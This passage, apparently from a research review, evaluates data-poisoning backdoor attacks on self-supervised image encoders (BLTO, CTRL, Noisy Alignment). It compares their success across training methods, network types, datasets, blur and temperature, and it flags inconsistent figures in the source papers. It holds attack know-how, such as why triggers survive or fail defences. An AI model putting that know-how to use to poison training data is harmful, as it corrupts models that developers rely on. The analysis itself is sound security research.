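Sun and colleagues also tested BLTO on a MoCo victim, again with a SimSiam surrogate and trucks from CIFAR-10. MoCo would be a useful addition because the other three methods don't use a queue of negatives. The reported ASR is 96.84 percent for BLTO, 95.54 percent for CTRL and 91.27 percent for the patch attack. However, the reported ASR for the encoder without a backdoor is 90.88 percent, while every such encoder scored about 10 percent on CIFAR-10 in the main test.

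Two of these figures also appear in another table in the same appendix, which shows how BLTO's success on SimCLR changes with batch size. In both tables, the first two ASRs are 90.88 and 91.27 percent, and the second is paired with an accuracy of 90.10 percent on clean images. The scores listed for the patch attack on MoCo are therefore identical to those of BLTO on its default SimCLR victim. Someone probably used the batch-size table as a template and didn't replace all the numbers.

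The accuracy figures look odd too. The encoder without a backdoor classified 85.41 percent of clean pictures correctly, while the three poisoned encoders reached between 89 and 91 percent. It's hard to see why poisoning would improve accuracy.

A copying error would easily explain the repeated figures. The 90.88 percent could instead be the success rate of BLTO's trigger on a clean MoCo encoder. That reading has some support, because Chen and colleagues report 80 to 90 percent for BLTO without backdoor training, and it would mean that poisoning adds only about 6 points to the attack on MoCo. But it doesn't explain why the figures repeat.

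The scores for CTRL and BLTO don't appear in the batch-size table and may be genuine, but they are surprising. CTRL's 95.54 percent is more than 60 points above its scores on the other CIFAR-10 victims in the paper. The MoCo victim also used a temperature (the constant $\tau$ in the loss) of 0.1, at which BLTO barely worked on SimCLR. The conference and web versions of the paper contain the same numbers, and Sun and colleagues' page on the conference site gives no correction. As it stands, the table is not usable evidence that BLTO transfers to MoCo or beats CTRL there.

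Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, which compares six poisoning attacks within one experimental framework. The victim models used SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam and MoCo v2 instead of the original MoCo. They rate BLTO's sensitivity to the choice of method as low and CTRL's as high. This supports the claim that BLTO's trigger transfers between methods, and it makes CTRL's near tie with BLTO in the MoCo table even stranger. However, Chen and colleagues measured much lower scores for BLTO on ImageNet-100, with wide gaps between methods.

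### Methods that nobody seems to have tested

SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam all date from 2019 and 2020. Dai and colleagues cite DINOv2 and CLIP, two widely used families of encoders, to show why contrastive learning matters, but they test only the older methods. There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of an optimized poisoning trigger on MoCo v3, DINO or any masked-image method. MoCo v3 is a later version of MoCo for vision transformers. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, trains one network to match the output of a slowly updated copy, without negative examples. Masked-image methods hide parts of a picture and train the network to fill them in.

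*Towards Imperceptible Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (2024), an early version of the paper on INACTIVE, comes closest to testing this. It covers seven training methods, including DINO, SwAV and CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions. But in INACTIVE the attacker modifies the encoder directly, so success on DINO doesn't show whether the attack would work if someone else trained a DINO encoder on poisoned pictures. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) studies masked-image methods, but it predates BLTO and so cannot have tested it.

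There is some reason to expect triggers to transfer to DINO and MoCo v3, because both, like BYOL, train an encoder to give similar outputs for two views of the same image. The usual explanation of how poisoning links a trigger to a class therefore applies to them as much as to BYOL.

Masked-image methods are harder to predict because they don't need to pull two views together. The patch attack had little success on Jigsaw and RotNet, the two older methods without this step, so masked-image training might resist poisoning too. But the network could also learn the association by filling in pictures. If the trigger covers the whole of a poisoned truck picture, the visible part of the trigger could help the network guess that the hidden part of the picture shows a truck. And if BLTO's trigger works mainly because it resembles the target class, it might fool a masked-image encoder that learned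 no association from the poison. Training such an encoder twice, with and without the poisoned pictures, would help distinguish these possibilities.

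## Does it work on other architectures, including vision transformers?

In the main tests of training methods, the attacker and the victim used the same type of network. A real attacker can't count on that, so Sun and colleagues also tried BLTO's trigger on other networks. It worked about as well on seven other convolutional networks as on the one they had tuned it on. It worked less well on the only vision transformer they tried, but the transformer's design may not be the cause.

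### Eight convolutional networks

As in the main CIFAR-10 test, Sun and colleagues tuned the trigger on a ResNet-18 surrogate trained with SimSiam. The eight victims each used a different network, but all were trained with SimCLR. Even the ResNet-18 victim therefore differed from the surrogate in training method. All eight victims shared this difference, so comparing them still isolates the effect of the network.

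ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 are deeper versions of ResNet-18. MobileNet-V2, ShuffleNet-V2 and SqueezeNet are compact networks that use less memory or computation. RegNetX and RegNetY are two versions of a newer design, and RegNetY adds a component that adjusts the weight of each internal feature map.

| Victim's network | Accuracy on clean pictures | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (same as surrogate) | 90.10% | 91.27% |
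| ResNet-34 | 90.75% | 90.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.81% | 90.75% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 81.47% | 91.49% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 87.83% | 87.52% |
| SqueezeNet | 79.09% | 88.93% |
| RegNetX | 87.50% | 93.42% |
| RegNetY | 89.31% | 86.75% |

The seven mismatched networks average 89.9 percent, which is 1.3 points below ResNet-18. The paper's own figures for BYOL differ by more than that, so the gap isn't evidence of a real loss. Similarity to the surrogate doesn't predict the scores. RegNetX scores highest, above even ResNet-18, while the closely related RegNetY scores lowest.

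The encoder's quality also made little difference. MobileNet-V2 and SqueezeNet classified about 80 percent of clean pictures correctly, about ten points below the ResNets, yet the trigger worked on them about as often. Across the eight networks, the correlation between clean accuracy and ASR is 0.02. Poisoning never changed a network's clean accuracy by more than 0.21 points, so an accuracy check would not have exposed the backdoor in any of them.

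Sun and colleagues see "excellent transferability" in these results, which is fair for convolutional networks on this dataset. But all eight networks are convolutional, three of them are ResNets, and the surrogate was always a ResNet-18. In the tests of training methods, the choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of victim. The same could be true of networks, in which case a trigger tuned on SqueezeNet might do worse on all eight.

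The steady scores may also depend little on what the victim encoders learned from the poison. Chen and colleagues found that BLTO's trigger often works on CIFAR-10 encoders that never trained on poisoned pictures. If that also holds here, the table mostly shows that eight convolutional networks recognize trucks by similar features. Testing BLTO's trigger on unpoisoned versions of all eight would help check this. Sun and colleagues report an ASR for only one unpoisoned network, the ResNet-18. It is about 10 percent, but they don't specify whether the test pictures carried BLTO's trigger.

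### A fixed trigger on the same networks

CTRL's trigger is fixed and involves no surrogate, so any difference in its success between networks must come from how readily they learn the pattern. Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and four of the same networks. The last column repeats BLTO's scores for comparison.

| Victim's network | Accuracy on clean pictures (CTRL test) | CTRL's ASR | BLTO's ASR |
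|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.5% | 85.3% | 91.27% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 76.4% | 79.8% | 91.49% |
| SqueezeNet | 74.7% | 54.8% | 88.93% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 76.2% | 38.3% | 87.52% |

CTRL beat the chance level of 10 percent on every network Li and colleagues tried, but its ASR on ShuffleNet-V2 was less than half that on ResNet-18. This result contradicts their conclusion that CTRL has a high ASR on all the other architectures, "indicating its insensitivity to the encoder model". The one example they give in the text, MobileNet-V2, had the highest ASR of the three alternatives to ResNet-18.

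The MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2 victims differ by 41.5 points in ASR but only 0.2 points in clean accuracy, so encoder quality can't explain the spread. Trigger strength may be a better explanation, since a pattern strong enough for ResNet-18 could be too faint for ShuffleNet-V2. Li and colleagues could have checked this by strengthening the trigger on ShuffleNet-V2, but they varied its strength only on their default network.

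CTRL dropped from 85 to 38 percent on ShuffleNet-V2 without using a surrogate, so a similar drop for an optimized trigger may not be due to a mismatch with its surrogate. Testing a fixed trigger on the same victims is a useful control because it gives a rough idea of how hard each network is to backdoor.

BLTO's scores on these four networks span only 4 points, compared with 47 for CTRL. Tuning may have made the trigger less dependent on the network, but the two papers used different tests. Sun and colleagues trained more accurate encoders and used a nearest-neighbor classifier with the full labeled training set, while Li and colleagues fitted a small neural network to 50 labeled pictures per class. In Sun and colleagues' setup, CTRL reached only 32 percent on ResNet-18, and its scores on the other networks could also be quite different from those Li and colleagues reported.

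The two attacks rank the networks almost identically, with SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet-V2 in the bottom two places both times. Perhaps these two are harder to backdoor. But with only four networks, two unrelated rankings would agree this closely about one time in six.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that their attack, Noisy Alignment, "generalizes across architectures", though they don't discuss individual networks. Each poisoned image places a picture of the target class beside another picture that carries a fixed colored patch, so that two random crops are likely to show the target class in one and the patch in the other. Chen and colleagues work out the best layout from the geometry of cropping, without using an encoder. Such an attack could plausibly work on many networks, since the cropping is the same for all of them. Its success would therefore be little evidence that a trigger fitted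 to one network transfers to others.

Dai and colleagues list "limited architecture portability" among the weaknesses of existing poisoning attacks, but they use "architecture" to mean training methods such as SimCLR and BYOL. Their criticism doesn't concern the type of network, so it doesn't contradict these claims.

### One vision transformer

Sun and colleagues' only transformer test used ImageNet-100, with the nautilus as the target class and 1 percent of the training data poisoned. They tuned the trigger on a ResNet-34 and used it against ViT-small/16, a small vision transformer that cuts pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The attack success rate was 82.66 percent, compared with 96.45 percent when the victim was a ResNet-34. Accuracy on clean pictures was 63.39 percent for the transformer and 71.33 percent for the ResNet-34.

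The trigger clearly still works on the transformer, since guessing would put only about 1 percent of pictures in the target class. But it fails on 17 percent of pictures instead of less than 4 percent, about five times as often. The choice of test pictures accounts for only about half a percentage point of uncertainty. Sun and colleagues report a single result, so the variation in ASR between training runs is unknown.

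The result is evidence of transfer to a non-convolutional network, as the paper claims. It doesn't show why the ASR dropped by 14 points, because the transformer victim was also a worse encoder. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks and usually need more data or longer training to match them. ImageNet-100 has only about 130,000 training images, and the paper doesn't specify the transformer's training length or settings.

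A single run with both a new architecture and a lower accuracy fits three explanations for the lower ASR. If the trigger works partly by resembling a nautilus, a transformer that hasn't learned to recognize a nautilus well may respond to it less. If the trigger depends on an association learned from the poison, insufficient training could have left that association weak. In either case, the ASR might recover with a better-trained transformer. But if the trigger depends on features that only convolutional networks use, better training wouldn't help the attacker.

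Some evidence counts against the weak encoder as the cause. On CIFAR-10, the less accurate convolutional networks were about as vulnerable to BLTO as the others. Chen and colleagues also trained a vision transformer from scratch on 50,000 captioned pictures, using CLIP's method of matching pictures to text. It classified only 16.2 percent of clean pictures correctly, but their attack had an ASR of 93.1 percent. Longer training can even weaken a backdoor. In Chen and colleagues' tests of CorruptEncoder, another attack with a visible trigger, the ASR reached 60 to 80 percent within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often declined.

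These experiments differ too much from the ViT test to settle the question. MobileNet-V2 and SqueezeNet are less accurate at least partly because they are small, which is different from being undertrained. The CLIP test used a visible patch, and the attacker also chose the captions of the poisoned pictures. Dai and colleagues compare control over captions to control over labels and consider attacks with that control easier.

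The transformer could also be a harder target for any trigger, as ShuffleNet-V2 was for CTRL. Sun and colleagues didn't test CTRL or the colored patch on their transformer, or tune a trigger on a transformer surrogate. If a trigger tuned that way also reached only about 83 percent ASR on the transformer victim, the mismatch between surrogate and victim architectures wouldn't explain the loss. If it reached 96 percent, the mismatch would probably explain most of the loss. To check the effect of training quality, they could stop training a ResNet-34 when its accuracy reaches 63 percent and then measure the ASR.

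### What might be different inside a transformer

A trigger has to survive the network's first layer before it can have any effect. In a vision transformer, this layer converts each patch into a shorter list of numbers, called a token, by multiplying its pixel values by a learned matrix $E$. If $x_p$ is a patch of the original picture and $\delta_p$ is the change that the trigger makes there, the patch's token is

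$$E(x_p + \delta_p) = E x_p + E\delta_p$$

leaving aside a term that encodes the patch's position. The trigger's entire contribution is $E\delta_p$. In the standard ViT-small/16, each patch has 768 pixel values (16 by 16 pixels in three colors) and each token has 384 numbers, so the matrix has to discard at least half of the possible directions of change. If the trigger lies mostly in those directions, the later layers receive almost nothing of it. The first layer of a standard ResNet is under no such pressure, because it produces more numbers than it takes in.

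A trigger tuned on a ResNet might therefore depend on details that a transformer discards. High-frequency patterns seem especially at risk, since a transformer can represent most of a natural image with coarser ones. This is conjecture, as no experiment seems to have tested it on triggers. The problem would affect CTRL, whose pattern is deliberately high-frequency, more than BLTO, if BLTO's trigger really consists of larger shapes such as the tentacle-like patterns that Sun and colleagues saw.

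The patch grid could also matter because a transformer's tokens, unlike the output of a convolutional filter, depend on how a repeated pattern lines up with the patch edges. Random cropping and resizing change that alignment between views, which might make the trigger harder to learn or might teach the transformer to recognize it in every alignment. Nobody seems to have tested this either.

Global attention could help the attacker. BLTO's trigger covers the whole image, and a transformer can combine its faint traces from distant patches in an earlier layer than a ResNet can. Whether combining them earlier affects how well a trigger works is also conjecture.

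Experiments with labeled data give no reason to think that transformers resist backdoors in general. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) compares two vision transformers with three convolutional networks and finds that a small visible square works slightly better as a trigger on the transformers. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha et al., 2022) finds that methods for locating the parts of an image that influence a decision highlight the trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks. Blocking the highlighted region at test time greatly reduced the ASR. The two kinds of network may process the same trigger differently even when the attack works on both. Blocking one region would probably be less effective against BLTO, whose trigger has no single location.

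A brief search found no test in the opposite direction, where a trigger tuned on a transformer is used to attack a ResNet. *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion* (2024) comes close, with a trigger that slightly erodes the pixels to which a transformer's attention is most sensitive. The attack works on several vision transformers, but the paper leaves its effect on convolutional networks to later research.

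## Does it work when the data differ?

BLTO's trigger worked just as well when Sun and colleagues mixed other images into the victim's training data, or when the victim built a classifier for a different dataset. But they never tuned the trigger on one dataset and used it to poison another. An attacker who has never seen the victim's data would have to do that, so their tests leave out the mismatch that probably matters most in practice.

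### Four ways the data can differ

Sun and colleagues' threat model assumes an attacker who hasn't seen the victim's data, but in their default experiments the attacker has the entire dataset. On CIFAR-10, the reference images are 500 trucks drawn at random from the training set, and the other 49,500 training images are the clean data used both to tune the trigger and to train the victim. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 are set up the same way, so the tests of other training methods and networks don't show whether the trigger works on data the attacker hasn't seen.

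A real attacker could face a mismatch in four places:

- The surrogate may train on different pictures from the victim, so the attacker tunes the trigger on the wrong data.
- Apart from the poison, the victim's training set may contain pictures unlike any the attacker has.
- The reference images may come from a different source than the victim's own pictures of the target class.
- The developer may build the classifier for a new dataset, called the downstream dataset, which may not even include the target class.

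The table lists what each experiment used. CTRL and Noisy Alignment have fixed triggers, so they can't show whether the choice of tuning data matters.

| Experiment | Data for tuning | Rest of the victim's training data | Reference images | Downstream dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLTO, default | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
| BLTO, mixture test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (apparently) |
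| BLTO, STL-10 test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
| CTRL, transfer test | none | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
| Noisy Alignment, shift test | none | ImageNet-100 | three other datasets | same as references (apparently) |

### Mixing CIFAR-100 into the training data

In the mixture test, the attacker poisons CIFAR-10 images, but the victim trains on a mix of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Poisoned images always make up 1 percent of the mix. The last column of the table below is not in the paper; it is the poisoning rate divided by CIFAR-10's share of the mix.

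| CIFAR-10's share of the mix | Clean accuracy | ASR | Share of the CIFAR-10 pictures that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.77% | 99.42% | 100% |
| 25% | 78.19% | 95.73% | 4% |
| 50% | 89.56% | 96.87% | 2% |
| 100% | 90.10% | 91.27% | 1% |

The bottom row is identical to the result for the default SimCLR victim, so the other victims probably also used SimCLR, with a classifier for CIFAR-10.

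Sun and colleagues conclude that the trigger transfers well to unseen data. The top row looks like the best evidence for this, because 99 percent of the victim's data came from another dataset, but the victim would train on no clean CIFAR-10 pictures. CIFAR-10 pictures and poisoned pictures each make up 1 percent of the mix, so a training set of 50,000 would contain 49,500 pictures from CIFAR-100 and 500 triggered trucks.

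The paper doesn't describe how the mix was assembled, so the poison may have been added on top of the 1 percent. Even then, half of the CIFAR-10 pictures would carry the trigger.

The ASR rises as CIFAR-10's share shrinks, possibly because the poison then takes up more of the truck class, leaving the encoder fewer clean trucks to learn from. The encoder also gets worse at recognizing CIFAR-10 pictures in general, which may make it easier for the trigger to outweigh the pictures' own features. However, clean accuracy didn't predict the ASR across the eight convolutional networks, so encoder quality is at best part of the explanation.

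The size of the mix may have changed too. Clean accuracy rises by 11 points between the 25 and 50 percent shares, then barely changes. This could be because the 50 percent mix was both datasets in full, or 100,000 pictures. In that case, the victim trained on 1,000 poisoned pictures, twice as many as in the default test. A better-controlled experiment would keep the numbers of clean and poisoned trucks fixed while adding CIFAR-100 pictures. The poisoning rate would then fall, as it would for a real attacker whose pictures end up in a larger collection than expected.

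Even a perfectly controlled mixture test would not show that a trigger tuned on one dataset works on pictures from another. The attacker tunes the trigger on CIFAR-10 pictures and adds it to CIFAR-10 trucks, and the test pictures apparently also come from CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 pictures never carry the trigger and are only mixed with the poisoned pictures during training. They are also fairly similar to the CIFAR-10 pictures. The two datasets share no classes, but both consist of 32-by-32-pixel photographs from the same large collection, and CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks and buses.

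The missing experiment is to tune the generator on CIFAR-100 and a few hundred trucks from the web, then use it to poison CIFAR-10. Transfer could be harder in this setup. By default, the surrogate trains on 4,500 clean trucks as well as the 500 triggered ones. With CIFAR-100 as the clean data, every truck in its training set would carry the trigger, unless the attacker also added clean ones. The surrogate might then represent trucks very differently from the victim model, which would matter most if BLTO's trigger works by imitating features of the target class.

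### A new downstream dataset with the same target class

Sun and colleagues also trained victim models on poisoned CIFAR-10 and built the classifiers from the STL-10 training set, which contains larger photographs in ten classes. This is a simpler test than the mixture because only the downstream dataset changes.

| Victim's method | ASR, CIFAR-10 downstream | ASR, STL-10 downstream | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, STL-10 |
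|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.27% | 94.74% | 90.10% | 76.73% |
| BYOL | 94.78% | 96.19% | 91.21% | 79.04% |
| SimSiam | 84.63% | 87.55% | 90.18% | 80.47% |

The ASR rose by 1 to 4 points for all three methods, while clean accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points. The ASR increases are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that the ASR dropped.

Nine of STL-10's ten classes are also in CIFAR-10, including trucks, the target class. The paper calls the two datasets totally different, with "no overlapping", but that is true only of the pictures. The encoder places triggered pictures near CIFAR-10 trucks, and it presumably places STL-10 trucks nearby too, since it classifies most STL-10 pictures correctly. The test supports the claim that the backdoor survives a change of photographs, but it doesn't show what happens if the developer's classes are new to the encoder.

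This test comes closer than the mixture test to putting the trigger on unfamiliar pictures. If the test pictures were from STL-10, as the lower accuracy suggests, a generator tuned only on CIFAR-10 succeeded on photographs from another source. But the victim had trained on poisoned pictures from CIFAR-10, and without the ASR for the same test pictures on a clean encoder, it's unclear how much that training contributed.

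### When the target class is missing downstream

If the downstream dataset has no truck class, the classifier can't predict "truck", so the usual ASR is meaningless. Li and colleagues therefore measured CTRL's effect on other datasets by how much the trigger lowers accuracy. They call this an untargeted attack because any wrong prediction counts.

The paper's main example is a SimCLR encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-100 and used with a classifier for CIFAR-10. The classifier labeled 55.7 percent of clean images correctly, but only 20.5 percent of triggered ones. Random guessing would get 10 percent right, so the trigger removed most of the classifier's accuracy above chance.

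This number isn't comparable with BLTO's scores on STL-10, because a 35-point drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the wrong answers all went to one class or were spread over nine. Li and colleagues also don't report a clean encoder's accuracy on the same triggered images in this test, so some of the drop might come from ordinary damage to the image rather than the backdoor. This is plausible because CTRL's default trigger is twice as strong at test time as in the poisoned data.

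They also report that when the poisoned class was "truck" and the downstream dataset didn't include it, triggered pictures were often classified as buses, pickup trucks or trains, but they don't give the rate. This would be expected if the poison moved the trigger toward trucks in the encoder's output, because a classifier will pick the closest class it has.

Such drift costs the attacker control over the exact label, but a developer can't make a poisoned encoder safe by leaving the target class out of the classifier. BLTO might behave similarly, since it also moves triggered pictures toward trucks, but all its published tests include the target class in the downstream task.

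### Reference images from another source

Chen and colleagues tested Noisy Alignment with reference images from outside the victim's dataset. The victims trained on ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2 or SimSiam. The references came from STL-10, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100-O, an ImageNet subset that doesn't overlap with ImageNet-100. The first row gives the matched scores from their main experiment.

| Source of the references | MoCo v2: clean accuracy | MoCo v2: ASR | SimSiam: clean accuracy | SimSiam: ASR |
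|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 68.3% | 84.8% | 66.5% | 97.1% |
| ImageNet-100-O | 61.1% | 77.1% | 54.7% | 84.3% |
| STL-10 | 70.2% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.2% | 42.9% | 53.5% | 49.8% |

The attack is weaker in every test with mismatched data. Its attack success rate (ASR) falls by 8 to 13 points with ImageNet-100-O and by more than 40 with CIFAR-10. If the classifiers were for STL-10 and CIFAR-10, the real decline is probably larger, because guessing gives a higher ASR with ten classes than with a hundred.

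It's not clear what Chen and colleagues changed. Their table lists a "Reference Dataset", while their text describes a mismatch between pretraining and downstream data. The clean accuracies suggest that the reference dataset and the downstream task changed together. Noisy Alignment poisons only about 650 pictures, or half a percent of the training set, so replacing the references in those pictures could hardly move clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 68 percent up to 70 or down to 52, whereas a different classification task easily could.

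The drop in ASR could come from the references, the new downstream task or both. Image quality is another possible cause, because CIFAR-10 pictures must be greatly enlarged to fit beside ImageNet photographs. One could separate these causes by keeping ImageNet-100 as the downstream dataset and taking references for one of its classes from the web.

In BLTO's STL-10 test, which is only loosely comparable, the downstream dataset changed but the references still came from the victim's training data, and the ASR didn't drop. This could mean that Noisy Alignment weakened because its references came from a different dataset. But nearly all the STL-10 classes also appeared in the training data of BLTO's victims, and ImageNet-100 may contain few pictures of the class Noisy Alignment targeted. Unlike Noisy Alignment, BLTO also uses its references to optimize the trigger. Poor references could therefore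 weaken both its trigger and its poisoned images, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### Do poisoning attacks need matching data?

Zhang and colleagues present INACTIVE partly as a solution to a weakness of BLTO and CTRL. They write that both attacks "rely on the downstream dataset matching the pre-training dataset distribution". If this were true, developers could avoid these backdoors by using an encoder on data unlike its training set, which many already do.

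They offer little evidence that poisoning attacks require matching data. Their comparison with BLTO uses CIFAR-10 for both the encoder and the classifier, and they justify this choice with the same claim, so the comparison can't support it. Its scores for BLTO and CTRL are identical to those in the original papers, so they don't appear to come from new experiments. BLTO's paper already contained the STL-10 result, which is hard to reconcile with a strict need for matching data.

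Zhang and colleagues tested CTRL's trigger across datasets, but they planted it with BadEncoder rather than by poisoning. BadEncoder is an older attack that modifies a trained encoder directly, as INACTIVE does. The average ASR over six pairs of datasets was 29.32 percent, which they cite to show that CTRL is ineffective on other downstream datasets.

The individual scores don't follow the similarity of the data. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 16.85 percent on STL-10, which has nearly the same classes, 40.91 percent on photographs of house numbers, and 97.95 percent on a dataset of traffic signs, which has none of the same classes. If mismatched data were the problem, STL-10 should have had the highest ASR of the three. Three other inconspicuous triggers planted in the same way did even worse on average than CTRL's, with ASRs between 11 and 26 percent. The problem may instead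 be that BadEncoder is bad at planting inconspicuous triggers.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible, because a poisoner who wants a particular wrong answer has to choose a class that the developer will later use, and Noisy Alignment weakened when the data changed. But INACTIVE's attacker also has to choose classes in advance, since the attack needs reference images for each downstream task and target class. With references from ImageNet-100-O, Noisy Alignment still reached 77 and 84 percent by poisoning alone. If the two subsets have no classes in common, the encoder had seen the target class only in the poisoned pictures.

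## Which training settings weaken triggers most?

Training settings, such as whether to blur the images and how long to train, can affect CTRL's fixed trigger more than the training method does, and blur nearly disables it. BLTO's optimized trigger still works when the images are blurred, but its surrogate was also trained with blur. Only lowering the temperature, a constant in SimCLR's loss, seems to stop BLTO, and the evidence for this is a table that conflicts with the rest of the paper.

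### One attack, one method, four scores

The CTRL and BLTO papers report very different scores for CTRL against SimCLR on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues report two more, one with Gaussian blur among the augmentations and one without.

| Test | Blur in training | Poisoned share of training set | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CTRL test | No | 1% | 80.5% | 85.3% |
| Re-test for BLTO | No | 1% | 89.84% | 32.18% |
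| Re-test for Noisy Alignment | Yes | 5% (apparently) | 72.4% | 22.0% |
| Re-test for Noisy Alignment | No | 5% (apparently) | 69.1% | 81.1% |

Chen and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, but they also mention about 2,500 poisoned images, which is 5 percent of CIFAR-10. The 0.5 percent rate fits their ImageNet-100 tests. They probably poisoned half of the target class in both datasets and reported the ImageNet-100 rate for both.

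The highest and lowest scores in the table differ by 63 points, but changing the method made less difference within each team's own setup. On CIFAR-10, the gap between CTRL's best and worst scores across methods was 23 points for Li and colleagues and 11 for Sun and colleagues. For Chen and colleagues, it was 11 points with blur and 41 without.

Dai and colleagues found a larger gap between methods for one attack, apparently CTRL. It reached 93.2 percent on one method and about 66 percent on BYOL, but only chance level on MoCo v2. The standard MoCo v2 recipe includes blur, which could have caused the failure rather than anything else about the method.

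Blur can't explain the 53-point gap between the first two rows, since neither team used it. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to their better encoder, but several other things differed too. Li and colleagues trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training set) at a temperature of 0.5, while the SimCLR experiment described in the BLTO appendix ran for 800 epochs at 0.2. The classifiers also differed, and the target class may have too, since BLTO's tests used trucks and at least one of the CTRL tests used class 0, airplanes.

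Trigger strength is another possible cause. CTRL usually doubles the trigger's strength on test images. Without the doubling, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of only 36 percent, close to the 32 percent in the BLTO paper. Sun and colleagues don't specify the strength they used at test time, and if they didn't double it, that alone could account for most of the gap. However, the 36 percent is uncertain, because another table in the CTRL paper gives 67.3 percent for what looks like the same weaker trigger.

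The fourth row shows that CTRL can work well in other researchers' experiments, although that victim had a weaker encoder and apparently five times as much poison.

This uncertainty also affects research on defenses. For example, *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used CTRL on SimCLR encoders to test a way of removing backdoors after training. How effective such a defense looks depends partly on how well CTRL worked on the encoder before the defense was applied.

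### Gaussian blur

The clearest evidence about any single setting comes from CIFAR-10 tests in which Chen and colleagues removed blur when training four kinds of victim.

| Victim's method | CTRL's ASR with blur | CTRL's ASR without blur |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 11.2% | 40.1% |
| BYOL | 13.4% | 67.9% |
| SimSiam | 13.4% | 68.5% |
| SimCLR | 22.0% | 81.1% |

Blur lowered the average attack success rate from 64 to 15 percent, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. MoCo v2 still has the lowest attack success rate without blur, so the choice of self-supervised method also has some effect.

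These victims weren't hard to backdoor in general. With blur, the colored patch reached 69.2 percent on the SimCLR victim, compared with 33.2 percent in the CTRL paper and 20.81 percent in the BLTO paper. The patch was larger and the amount of poison was higher than in those papers, but CTRL remained weak with the same amount of poison.

Two teams found that CTRL's trigger was also weak on ImageNet-100 when training included blur. Random guessing would give an ASR of about 1 percent on this dataset. When Sun and colleagues added blur to a SimSiam victim's training, CTRL's ASR fell from 35.62 to 1.04 percent. Chen and colleagues used blur in all their main tests on ImageNet-100, and CTRL's ASR was between 0.1 and 4.7 percent across the four methods.

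The frequencies in CTRL's trigger explain much of this. Its pattern consists of fine ripples, which people find hard to see, and blur removes fine detail first. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ multiplies the height of a ripple with frequency $\omega$ by

$$e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$$

CTRL strengthens frequency components 15 and 31. Component 31 is the highest in an image 32 pixels wide. A blur with $\sigma = 1$ pixel leaves about a third of component 15 and 1 percent of component 31, counting the blur in only one direction. Chen and colleagues used blurs with $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 2 pixels.

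Test pictures aren't blurred, so the trigger reaches the poisoned encoder intact and still fails, probably because the encoder has learned to ignore it. During training, each picture had a 50 percent chance of being blurred. If that chance applies to each view separately, half of all pairs contain one blurred view and one sharp one. For a poisoned picture of a truck, the encoder is then trained to produce similar outputs for a view with the full ripples and a view with almost none, which is easiest to do by ignoring the ripples.

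BLTO's score barely changed in the same test on ImageNet-100, going from 98.58 percent without blur to 99.13 percent with it. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that their trigger can survive whatever augmentations the victim uses. But their surrogate trained with blur by default, so the victim with blur used the same augmentations, method and type of network as the surrogate. The result shows that an attacker who expects blur can prepare for it, which is an advantage over CTRL.

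The default victim was the mismatched one because it trained without blur, an augmentation the attacker had prepared for. The mismatch lowered the attack's score by about half a point, though scores this close to 100 percent could hide a larger effect. Testing a trigger tuned without blur on a victim that uses it would be more informative. Another test would give the victim an augmentation that the surrogate never had, such as solarization, which inverts bright pixels and is part of BYOL's original recipe. Nobody seems to have published either test.

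Chen and colleagues write that BLTO, like CTRL, is especially sensitive to augmentations, and they use this to explain its lower scores on ImageNet-100. They removed blur only for CTRL, so their experiments don't show that blur weakens BLTO.

Adding random noise to the training pictures can also weaken a fixed trigger. Li and colleagues tested this as a possible defense against CTRL, which kept a high ASR at noise levels up to 16 on a 0 to 255 scale. At 25, its ASR dropped to 16 percent, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 2.1 points.

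Noisy Alignment relies on random cropping. When Chen and colleagues required every crop to cover at least 80 percent of the picture, the attack's ASR fell from 82.3 to 0.5 percent. But accuracy also fell, from 66.1 to 42.9 percent, which few developers would accept. Larger crops would probably help little against BLTO, because its trigger covers the whole picture and doesn't need to be separated from the target.

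### Temperature

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much of SimCLR's push between different pictures goes to those that already look most alike to the encoder. For a view $i$, the share that falls on another view $k$ is proportional to

$$e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau}$$

A hypothetical example shows how much temperature can matter. In a batch of 512 pictures, 1 percent of them poisoned, each poisoned view has 1,022 negatives, about 10 of which come from other poisoned pictures. Suppose the view's similarity is 0.9 to those 10 and 0.1 to the rest. The 10 poisoned negatives then receive 97 percent of the push at a temperature of 0.1, but 3 percent at 0.8.

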